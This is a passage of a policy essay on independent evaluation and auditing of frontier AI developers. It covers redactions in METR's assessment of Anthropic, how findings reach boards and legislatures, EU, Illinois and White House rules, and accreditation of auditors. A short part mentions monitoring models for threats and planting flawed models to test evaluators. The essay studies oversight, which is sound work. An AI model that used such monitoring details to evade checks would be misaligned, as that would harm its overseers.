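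Even so, an evaluator can often publish something less revealing than the raw evidence. It could present a secret measure as an index, starting at 100 in October 2025, without naming the measure or its units. It could publish a company's forecasts once the dates they cover have passed, which would also let readers see how accurate the forecasts were. METR and Anthropic may have considered such methods and found that they still revealed too much, but a developer that rejects them all should explain why.

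Cotra's third benefit is harder to restore. METR has a good reputation and disclosed the weaknesses of its assessment in detail, so readers can reasonably give its hidden evidence some weight. But a careless evaluator could publish the same conclusion with the same gaps, and readers could not tell that its work was worse.

### How the safeguards would have worked

A closed list of grounds for redaction would prevent the most arbitrary removals. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for something similar in its letter. In November, Anthropic could remove anything non-public. But a list that included "information that could accelerate other developers" would have changed little, since Anthropic could have removed the same evidence on that ground. The list has to name specific things, such as training methods or amounts of computing power. Developers could also apply it to their own risk reports. The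 list would not cover a company's doubts about whether it has crossed a safety threshold.

A ban on removing information because it is unfavorable is harder to enforce, because a developer can nearly always give another reason. The evaluator could test that reason by offering a substitute sentence that presents the finding as equally severe but omits the confidential details. If the developer rejects every such sentence, it probably objects to the finding itself.

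A statement of whether the redactions affect the conclusions has already been useful, because the public learned from it what Anthropic had removed. The contract should bar the developer from redacting this statement. The statement's main weakness is that the evaluator has to write it. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, so an evaluator in a less secure position might describe a serious gap as minor. Marking every redaction where it occurs would help, as would saying whether the public evidence is enough to support each main conclusion.

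A developer could have ten working days to request redactions, after which the evaluator could publish. Unfixed security flaws would need an exception. This deadline would have made no difference in November, since METR published seven days after its work at Anthropic ended. The *Frontier Risk Report* took longer, partly because METR first wrote private reports for the companies. Delays matter more as AI progress speeds up. If Anthropic now makes progress twice as fast as it used to, a two-month delay covers as much progress as four months did before.

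The remaining safeguard, an unredacted copy for a third party, is in dispute in Britain. On November 27, the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She accepted that the redactions made the conclusions hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

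The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that day in a letter with the same title, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason to keep the material from the public was not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. That is true of the reason Anthropic gave, which concerned other AI developers. Anthropic could still worry that a committee of politicians might leak the material, but that would be an argument for choosing a more secure reader, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with the company on the security of its models. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

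It would be better to name the third party in the contract, before anyone knows what the evaluator will find. The third party could then state publicly whether each redaction fit the agreed list and whether someone with the full text would reach a different conclusion. Anthropic has allowed something close to this for its own reports. It shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR commented on the redactions. No outsider is known to have done the same for METR's November assessment.

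The third party would also need permission to look beyond the redactions, because a developer that writes its own report can omit information from the start instead of redacting it later. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February 2026 risk report, noted that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

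### Questions for readers

A reader can learn a lot about how far to trust a report from its notes on process, which are often at the very beginning or end. These questions apply to any report that a developer could review:

- **Which rights did the developer have?** If the report doesn't say, a cautious reader should allow for a veto.
- **What did the developer remove or ask to change?** "No redactions" means more if the evaluator also says that it did not soften its conclusions.
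- **Is the published evidence enough to support the main conclusion?** If not, the reader is relying on the evaluator's judgment and should consider its record and its conflicts of interest.
- **Did the scope shrink after the work began?** A canceled check leaves no gap in the text.
- **Has anyone independent of both organizations read the full version?** If so, it matters whether they could comment on omissions as well as redactions.
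- **How old is the evidence?** An accurate account of a developer's models in March may be a poor guide to the models it is using in May.

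## Taking findings past the organization under review

An accurate and complete report can still achieve nothing if only the people it criticizes can act on it. When a reviewer reports solely to the organization under review, managers can shelve a finding, or promise a fix and then drop it, and nobody with power over them will notice. The reviewer may also stop spending time on subjects that managers ignore. The law left the Panel in this position for nearly four decades.

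### The Panel's route to Congress

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel now sends its annual report to NASA and Congress at the same time. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) opens with nearly identical letters to NASA's acting Administrator, the president of the Senate and the Speaker of the House, and includes a chapter on what Congress could do about the risks. No other NASA advisory panel reports to both the Administrator and Congress, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Praises NASA's Response To Starliner CFT Anomalies* (2024).

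Members can also testify, but only when a committee invites them. NASA's *ASAP Minutes from Public Meetings* lists nine hearings between June 2009 and January 2018 and none since. The Panel still briefs Congress, but briefings usually put less public pressure on NASA than hearings do.

The Panel's formal recommendations are probably its most useful tool. Each has a number, and NASA answers it in writing, but the Panel decides when to close it. NASA's public tracking table, *ASAP Recommendations*, covers 26 recommendations from 2014 to 2022 and lists 19 as closed, six as open, and one without a status. NASA replied three times between 2016 and 2018 to a recommendation about human spaceflight mishaps, but the table still lists it as open.

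In its 2021 report, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel recommended that NASA manage Artemis, its program to return astronauts to the Moon, as an integrated program. Several offices ran parts of it at the time. NASA replied on June 13, 2022, and later created a Moon to Mars Program Office that brought those offices under one hierarchy. The Panel closed a major recommendation on Artemis management at the end of 2023, about two years later (Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, 2024).

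NASA's table still lists this recommendation as open, although NASA has satisfied the Panel. The appendices to the Panel's annual reports are a better source.

The Panel can also recommend that Congress itself take action. In 2020 it recommended that Congress designate a lead agency for civil space traffic management, which includes warning satellite operators about debris. It closed the recommendation in 2024, after Congress funded an office in the Department of Commerce to do the work.

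### The warnings before Columbia

The Panel's best-known warning reached Congress but did not prevent a disaster. In its annual report for 2001, the Panel warned that NASA's budgets were too small to maintain the shuttle's level of safety, let alone improve it. In April 2002, Richard Blomberg, who had chaired the Panel, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so concerned about the shuttle, though he did not expect an accident on the next few flights. He feared that NASA was postponing upgrades and repairs to pay for current operations, and that nobody would know when the safety margin had become too thin.

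NASA kept flying the shuttle, and in November 2002 it revised its budget plans to put more money into extending the shuttle's life, which at least partly addressed the reviewers' concerns. Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, because a piece of foam had struck its wing during launch.

The warning does not seem to have changed any decision about Columbia's last flight. It might not have saved the crew even if NASA had followed it fully, because it concerned budgets and upgrades rather than foam. Congress sets NASA's budget, so it was the right audience for a complaint about money. But a general warning that margins are shrinking doesn't identify which part to fix or which flight to delay.

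NASA may also have removed some of the Panel's members because of their criticism. Days after the accident, the New York Times reported that NASA had removed five of the nine members around the time of the warnings, and that some of them believed the agency wanted to suppress their views. NASA denied this and said it had wanted new people with different skills. Whatever the reason, the Panel's access to Congress did not prevent NASA from removing its members.

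### Artemis III and Starliner

The Panel gave a more specific warning about Artemis III, which NASA had planned as a Moon landing after a single crewed flight around the Moon, Artemis II. In its 2023 annual report, the Panel objected to how many things NASA would attempt for the first time on Artemis III. It repeated the concern at a public meeting on December 19, 2025, according to ISS Tracker's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*. In the annual report that NASA released on February 25, 2026, the Panel formally recommended that NASA re-examine the mission's objectives and design.

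NASA changed the plan two days later, CBS News reported. Artemis III will now stay in low Earth orbit to test new spacesuits and one or both lunar landers. According to CSIS's *What Comes Next for Artemis?*, NASA aims to launch the mission in mid-2027 and has moved the landing to Artemis IV, in 2028 at the earliest.

The published report can hardly have started the change, because two days is too short to redesign a Moon program. NASA quotes its Administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying that the agency was "already on the path" and that the report added urgency. NASA also had a practical reason for the change, since neither lander could have been ready for a crewed landing in 2027, according to The Space Review. The Space Review adds that the change also addressed criticism from the Panel and others. The Panel had been making that criticism for about two years, so it probably strengthened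 the case for a decision that the delays already favored.

Representative Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, asked how NASA's new plan would address the Panel's recurring findings, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Makes a "Course Correction" for the Artemis Program*. Babin had called for stronger accountability, without demanding any particular change, in an earlier statement on the annual report published by the House Science Committee.

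The Panel's record on Boeing's Starliner capsule is less flattering. Starliner developed several problems on its first crewed flight in 2024, and NASA brought it home without its two astronauts, who stayed on the space station. Panel members sat in on NASA's deliberations that summer. SpacePolicyOnline reported that the Panel's chair, Susan Helms, afterward praised the agency's "healthy safety culture".

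In February 2026 Isaacman reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), he blamed systemic failures in decision-making and leadership as well as technical flaws. The Panel was praising the decision about how to bring the crew home, while Isaacman was assessing the program's wider history, so the two judgments do not flatly contradict each other. Still, the praise looks generous in hindsight, and reviewers who report directly to Congress can give it mistaken reassurance as easily as warnings.

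That line may still have encouraged NASA to be open. The Space Review reported that Isaacman began his press conference on the reclassification by noting that the Panel was about to brief Congress on its annual report. In that report, the Panel recommended that NASA declare mishaps and serious close calls promptly. NASA might have reclassified the flight anyway, but it had good reason to speak before Congress heard from the Panel.

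The Panel also checked later whether anything had improved. In mid-2026, Panel member Kent Rominger said that Boeing's mission managers now work directly with NASA's (Spaceflight Now, 2026). An AI evaluator on a six-week contract might not be around to do this kind of follow-up.

### Possible steps for AI evaluators

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the Panel's right to report to Congress. In METR's March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, the company fixed some serious problems quickly, but METR's public report describes no formal process for handling a refusal. Charnock and colleagues propose a series of steps for such cases.

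| Who hears the concern | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A named senior employee | Proposed as a formal duty; evaluators already share findings with staff | May play down bad news or lack the authority to act |
| The board or a trust | Proposed | May lack independence or the power to compel action |
| A government body | Proposed for exceptional cases | Developers may refuse to host evaluators on these terms |
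| The public | Already happens, usually subject to redaction | Has little direct power and may not see the key evidence |

The senior employee would be formally responsible for reviewing the findings and overseeing the company's response. Naming someone stops a finding from getting stuck in the team it criticizes. At Anthropic, this person could be the responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish. But he defended the November redactions, so an evaluator with a complaint about them would need someone else to hear it.

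If the senior employee did not resolve a serious concern, the evaluator could take it to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues suggest OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

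The Trust would therefore be most useful against a careless manager and least useful against a decision the founders and staff support. It could still ask awkward questions, but to do this well it would need technical advice, which it could get from an evaluator that does not work for Anthropic.

The evaluator could report the gravest concerns, such as possible violations of law or imminent threats to safety, to a government body in a tailored report with few redactions. The contract would name the body and set the threshold for reporting in advance, so that the evaluator would not have to argue about either during an emergency. Developers may resist, because such a report could lead to an investigation. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, a developer can avoid that risk by not hosting evaluators.

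Public reports can prompt officials to act without formal escalation. AP (2026) reported METR's main finding about Anthropic's pace on the day METR published it, and the British parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted text about three weeks later.

Charnock and colleagues do not specify what should trigger each step. A simple rule would send a serious finding to the board if the senior employee had not resolved it within 30 days, and to the government body after another 30 days. Findings of imminent danger would go to both immediately. An evaluator on a six-week assignment would have left before the second deadline, so the contract would have to let it check the fix afterward.

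In the United States, a financial auditor must report to a company's board if management fails to deal with a serious illegal act, and the company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the auditor does not receive a copy of that notice in time, it must send its report to the Commission itself, even if it resigns. AI evaluators could adopt the same sequence for severe risks, but they would first have to agree on what counts as severe. Auditors have an easier task because the law defines the offenses they report.

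The most practical idea to borrow from the Panel may be its system for tracking recommendations. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, when, and why they reject the rest, and then report regularly on their progress. This would be a large improvement, since most serious findings about AI models have no public record of a proportionate response. The evaluator should decide when to close a recommendation, as the Panel does, because a developer could otherwise mark its own promises as fulfilled. The process would have to move faster, since several generations of models would be released during a two-year wait.

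### What a reviewer can do when ignored

If the organization under review does not act on an evaluator's concern, the evaluator can publish its disagreement, withdraw from the engagement or, if an individual, resign. Publishing a dissent is usually the best first step, because the evaluator keeps its access and can check whether anything changes. The evaluator may lose some goodwill and perhaps the next contract. It also needs a contract that allows publication, and a developer may redact the evidence that makes the dissent persuasive.

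An evaluator that withdraws loses its access and any fee, and the public may lose its only outside view of the company. A developer that found the evaluator troublesome might be relieved. Withdrawal puts pressure on a developer mainly when the evaluator is hard to replace and can explain why it left. When an auditor leaves an American public company, the company must announce this within four business days and disclose certain disagreements, and the auditor states whether it agrees with the company's account. An evaluator's contract could include the same terms, so that the public could tell a departure over a safety dispute from the end of a contract.

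A reviewer can protest by resigning when their organization will not protest. According to the New York Times report, a sixth member of the Panel, the retired admiral Bernard Kauderer, quit in protest at the removal of his colleagues. A Panel member gives up little money by resigning, but an evaluator may lose a full-time salary and would normally still be bound by a nondisclosure agreement. Resignations also let the organization under review choose replacements, as in 2003, when the Administrator replaced the whole Panel. A reviewer who is unhappy but still effective should therefore probably stay and dissent.

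### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

METR's disagreement with Anthropic in November 2026 shows that a reviewer can publish its dissent without any formal escalation. They disagreed over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's factor-of-two threshold by July. METR was not accusing Anthropic of an obvious error. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

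Anthropic changed its own position over about two weeks, mostly in filings for its planned sale of shares.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Anthropic's original filing | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review | The July models had plausibly crossed it |
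| November 9 | Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met it, though the assessment was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | The company had met it |

The last two entries are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. As its policy allows, Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Waiting for proof would be risky because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened.

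There is no public evidence that METR's review caused the announcement. Three days before METR published, Anthropic had warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. It also did not concede METR's point about July, since it relied on expectations about later models. Anthropic had been discussing the same data with METR since August, so METR's work may have influenced the company privately, but the two may also simply have drawn similar conclusions from the data.

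Oddly, the announcement reached the public through the prospectus. Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so most people would have learned of it only from someone who had read the filing. Securities law gives a company strong reasons to keep investors accurately informed, and here they got an important safety update before the company published a fuller explanation. But investors mainly need to know what could affect the value of their shares, so a filing written for them is a poor substitute for a report to a safety body.

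Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. The policy calls for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company records critical AI development activity and uses AI to look for threats from people and models. The company also plans more security research, tougher tests of its safeguards and systematic checks of its models' alignment. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. Anthropic largely decides whether it has carried out its plans, subject to outside review of its risk reports.

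Outsiders also cannot check the forecast behind the announcement. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic had redacted forecasts for future models, along with other evidence, from METR's assessment five days earlier. If METR's contract had named the Trust or a government body as a recipient of the full assessment, someone outside the company's management could have compared those forecasts with the new determination and asked whether the planned safeguards would be ready in time.

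## Who enforces independence

METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic because its contract allowed this, but Anthropic is free to offer narrower terms next time. Many of the protections AI evaluators have today depend on a developer's goodwill in this way. Their reliability depends largely on who could punish violations.

### Promises, contracts, standards and laws

If a developer has only promised publicly that an evaluator may publish its findings freely, and then blocks an unfavorable report, the evaluator can complain and journalists can cover the story, but usually nobody can sue. The main exceptions in the United States are companies that deceive consumers, which the Federal Trade Commission can punish, and companies that mislead investors.

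A company can make its promise of independence harder to break. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta paid for the board through an irrevocable trust that initially received $130 million over six years. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, the trust holds the board members' contracts, and its trustees must consent before a contract ends. On paper, this protects members from dismissal better than the Panel's statute does, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

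If the developer's promise to the evaluator were in a contract, the evaluator could sue if the developer broke it, but it might choose not to in the hope of being hired again. The public generally can't sue in its place, and if the evaluator agrees to drop the clause, there is no breach to sue over.

Professions enforce their own standards by expelling members or revoking qualifications they need to work. AI evaluators have a standard, AEF-1, but no professional body can suspend an evaluator that gives false answers on its checklist.

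A lenient review can suit both the developer and the evaluator, but a law lets the state punish a breach even if neither of them objects. The Panel's rules are law, so a member who reviews a company while owning its shares can go to prison, and an Administrator cannot lawfully cancel the annual report. To create equivalent rules for AI evaluators, legislators would have to define independence, require developers to undergo outside review, and give someone other than the developer the power to enforce both.

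### The European code

The European Union has come close to a general duty to use external evaluators. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a chapter on safety and security. Appendix 3.5 of that chapter requires developers that sign the code to have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons.

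The appendix exempts a developer from using external evaluators in two cases. One is that its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The other is that the developer searched early, for example with a public call, and still could not appoint anyone qualified.

Both exceptions are sensible, since testing every minor variant would waste the time of scarce specialists, and some risks may have no available evaluator. But the developer initially decides whether either exception applies. It could also fail to find an evaluator because its terms were so restrictive that good ones refused them. Regulators should ask to see the terms it offered as well as the advertisement.

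The code is voluntary, but following it is a convenient way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violating it. But a developer can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and try to show compliance another way. The Commission therefore has no simple way to punish a developer for choosing a friendly evaluator, though it could conclude that a friendly evaluation did not satisfy the act.

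### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has gone further than the code by requiring outside audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and that no other state had required independent audits of AI developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

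The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the act's main safety provisions. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of such models.

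The act's definition of independence bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the results. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the definition doesn't address the auditor's hope of being hired again. The act also doesn't define "financial interest". Accenture, which is both Anthropic's paid evaluator and a major customer, could audit Anthropic if the term covers only ownership, but probably could not if it covers large commercial relationships.

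The rules on individuals require disclosure, but someone with a conflict may still work on the audit. The audit report must name the people involved, give any conflicts of interest they have, and explain how the auditor manages conflicts. This requirement is broader than the questions in AEF-1 because it isn't limited to particular kinds of ties.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer published a safety framework and followed it, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass. However, the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and a developer can face a penalty under the act for breaking its own framework. If Anthropic committed in its framework to let METR publish reports without a veto, it could face a penalty for blocking one. Anthropic could avoid the penalty by deleting the commitment first, but it would have to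 publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the act. The developer then publishes the audit report and may redact it only on listed grounds, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing what it removed. These rules would probably have allowed many of Anthropic's redactions in November.

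The state has less access than the auditor. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the redacted report, and the act lets the developer keep the redactions even if they ask to see more. But the act also exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so legislators may have expected officials to obtain some. Illinois should give them a clear right to the full text, because enforcers who can't read the evidence have to rely on the developer's word about whether it broke the law.

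Under the Illinois act, only the attorney general can seek penalties for a missing audit, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the European act, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million, 100 times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. The Illinois penalties apply only to developers, so the act does not punish an auditor that knowingly clears a noncompliant client. Its whistleblower protections cover developers' staff who handle safety risks, but apparently not the auditor's staff.

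These weaknesses may partly reflect how hard it is to pass any audit requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York initially passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Illinois also faced a fierce technology lobby, though Anthropic and OpenAI were not part of it.

California's SB 813 of September 2026 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate organizations as independent verifiers if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to use one. Illinois does require an audit, but it does not license the auditors. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by an organization licensed through the Department of Commerce.

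### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred a promise. On September 29, 2026, the president and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

- The developer has internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
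- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

The board committee would let outside reviewers bypass management, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

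The accord also had no deadlines at first. On December 3 the White House published some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and aim to convene its independent board committee by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

A company that has four weeks to hire an auditor will probably choose one it already knows. Anthropic and OpenAI already host evaluators, so the deadline may change little for them. It may change more at companies that have had less outside review, even if they choose their first auditor for convenience.

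*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls, agree to examine only some of them, and then give a favorable opinion on its own work. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules could bring it business. But her criticism is sound, because two developers could keep the same promise even if one had a demanding review and the other had almost none.

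### Levels of assurance

Readers could more easily tell those reviews apart if reviewers stated how much each one could establish. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly judge a particular system. At higher levels, they accept less without verification and examine the whole organization.

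Level 1 matches the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all of the most capable AI. They recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 requires more non-public information than Level 1, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

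A single review can span two levels, as METR's November assessment of Anthropic did. METR examined internal data from across the company, which resembles Level 2, but relied on Anthropic's own measurements of its unreleased models, which is closer to Level 1. An accurate label might have to give a level for each conclusion.

The levels do not measure independence. An auditor with a stake in the company could have excellent access and still be lenient. The labels would help most when a developer presents a limited review as a thorough one. Someone would also have to check the labels, since auditors and developers would both like to claim a high level.

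Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to expire when those assumptions stop being true. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations*, so about six could appear between annual audits in Illinois. Some commercial reviewers already test more often. Desai describes a new service that combines a conventional review of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

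### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose two institutions to keep auditors honest and competent. An accreditation program would certify auditors at different tiers and for different specialties. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would hold them to account, for instance by revoking their accreditation. The government would have final approval over the nonprofit's standards, but the nonprofit could change its methods as quickly as a private organization.

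The model for enforcing independence is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Until then, American auditors had largely policed themselves. Any firm that audits companies listed in the United States must now register with the board.

The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors select particular audits and read the auditor's working papers to check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, without repeating the whole audit. If they criticize a firm's system of quality control, the firm has 12 months to fix it, and the board publishes the criticism only if the firm misses that deadline.

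The board can fine a firm, bar an individual from the work, or revoke the firm's registration, which ends its business with listed companies. The firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which also approves the board's budget. Companies and brokers must pay the fees that fund the board and face legal action if they don't.

This kind of inspection may suit AI better than the back-checks in Gujarat would. An inspector would only need to judge whether the evaluator's evidence supported its conclusion, not how dangerous the model is. The inspector would need the evaluator's notes and test records, so contracts that require evaluators to delete their notes would make inspection nearly impossible.

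Inspectors also need safeguards against conflicts of interest. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired people from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and obtained confidential information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams. An AI oversight body would need cooling-off periods from the start because it would hire from the same small group of specialists that evaluators and developers hire from.

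### Insufficient evidence as a finding

*Key Institutional Considerations* applies similar ideas to what it calls independent verification organizations, which are expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. An oversight body would license them for particular kinds of work and review some of their evaluations, including some chosen at random. An organization with serious or repeated failings would get no new assignments and could lose its license. Organizations also could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate.

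The most useful proposal deals with missing evidence by having the evaluator write down, before testing, what it needs to see. A company that objected to a request would have to suggest an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision if the two could not agree. If evidence were still missing, the evaluator would report what passed, what failed and what it could not assess, and a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence would count as a valid result.

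Suppose a developer has 20 safeguards and withholds the records for five. The evaluator finds that 14 of the other 15 work. A report that left out the five would give a success rate of 93%. Under the proposed rule, the report would list 70% of the safeguards as working, 5% as failing and 25% as unknown. The Panel's 2014 complaint about the Commercial Crew Program was a finding of this kind.

The rule works only if an unknown result has consequences. If the developer knew that two of the five safeguards would fail, it would still prefer "unknown" to "failed". Regulators and customers should therefore treat missing evidence as a failure after a reasonable deadline, unless the arbitrator agrees that the company has a good reason to withhold it. Evaluators could also report "unknown" to avoid a difficult judgment, so the oversight body would need to check that they had good grounds.

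### Objections and replies

Licensing does not stop reviewers from competing to please their clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks paid credit rating agencies with official government status to rate their securities. *Key Institutional Considerations* recounts that if one agency refused a bank a top rating, the bank could go to another. The accounting board has a similar limitation, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they examined, although they choose many audits because those audits look risky.

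*Key Institutional Considerations* answers the objection by proposing to combine licensing with a pooled fund whose administrator assigns the evaluators. A company could challenge an evaluator over a documented conflict or a gap in qualifications, but could not pick the replacement. Evaluators with better quality reviews would be more likely to get further work. The objection is therefore strong against licensing alone but much weaker when evaluators are also assigned independently.

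The oversight body could also test evaluators directly. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests mixing simulated cases into their normal work without telling them. For example, a cooperating developer could give an evaluator a model with a planted flaw. An evaluator that missed it might be careless or lenient.

Government control brings a different danger, since officials could use licenses to protect favored companies or punish critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework under which the federal government currently reviews the most capable models. While the framework remains secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat all developers alike.

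A private body could be safer from politics, though not completely protected. *Key Institutional Considerations* gives the example of ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees through expert reviews, published criteria and formal appeals. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is also a nonprofit, but in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The provision failed in the Senate.

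A private body also has little power unless the law or large customers require its approval. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments make audits a condition of buying AI, which would give developers a reason to comply even without a general mandate. The best compromise is probably a nonprofit funded by a fixed levy, with published standards and a right for evaluators to challenge license revocations in court.

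Accreditation may also entrench a few large firms, because small ones cannot afford the paperwork. This can weaken enforcement as well as competition. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, the five giant accounting firms became four, and regulators have since had to consider what would happen if another failed. AI has so few evaluators that revoking one's license could leave nobody to review a particular risk. The evaluator would know this, so the threat of revocation would do little to deter it.

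*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes lowering the barrier to entry by licensing evaluators for narrow categories of work, adjusting the paperwork to their size, and letting specialists work under a lead organization. The pooled fund would also offer grants to new entrants. These measures should help, but they will take years to produce more specialists. Until then, the oversight body should have milder penalties, such as requiring an evaluator to redo a weak assessment at its own expense.

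Desai raises a related concern that small AI developers might be unable to afford reviews designed for the largest companies. The revenue threshold in Illinois mostly avoids this problem, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

### Safeguards and their enforcers

| Safeguard | Threat it addresses | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ethics law for the Panel | Members' financial stakes | Prosecutors and ethics officials | In force |
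| AEF-1 | Undisclosed conflicts of interest | Evaluators themselves | In force, but voluntary |
| External evaluators under the EU code | Developers judging their own models | The European Commission, indirectly through the AI Act | In force for developers that signed |
| Annual audit in Illinois | Developers ignoring their own safety frameworks | The state attorney general | Enacted; applies from January 2028 |
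| Designation of verifiers in California | Unqualified or dependent evaluators | The Government Operations Agency | Enacted, but no developer has to use one |
| External auditor under the White House accord | Developers judging their own controls | Nobody | Pledged; companies are to hire by December 31, 2026 |
| Assurance levels | Readers overestimating what a review established | An accrediting body, once one exists | Proposed |
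| Accreditation and an auditor of auditors | Careless or lenient evaluators | A nonprofit with government-approved standards | Proposed |
| Insufficient evidence as a valid finding | Developers withholding records | The oversight body, and anyone who relies on the report | Proposed |
| Pooled funds | Evaluators' dependence on a client | The fund's administrator | Proposed |
| Cooling-off periods for AI evaluators | The promise of a job at the developer | The evaluator's employer or a licensing body | Proposed |
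| Ban on retaliation, from the AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Punishment for harsh findings | A court, if the contract includes the ban | Proposed |
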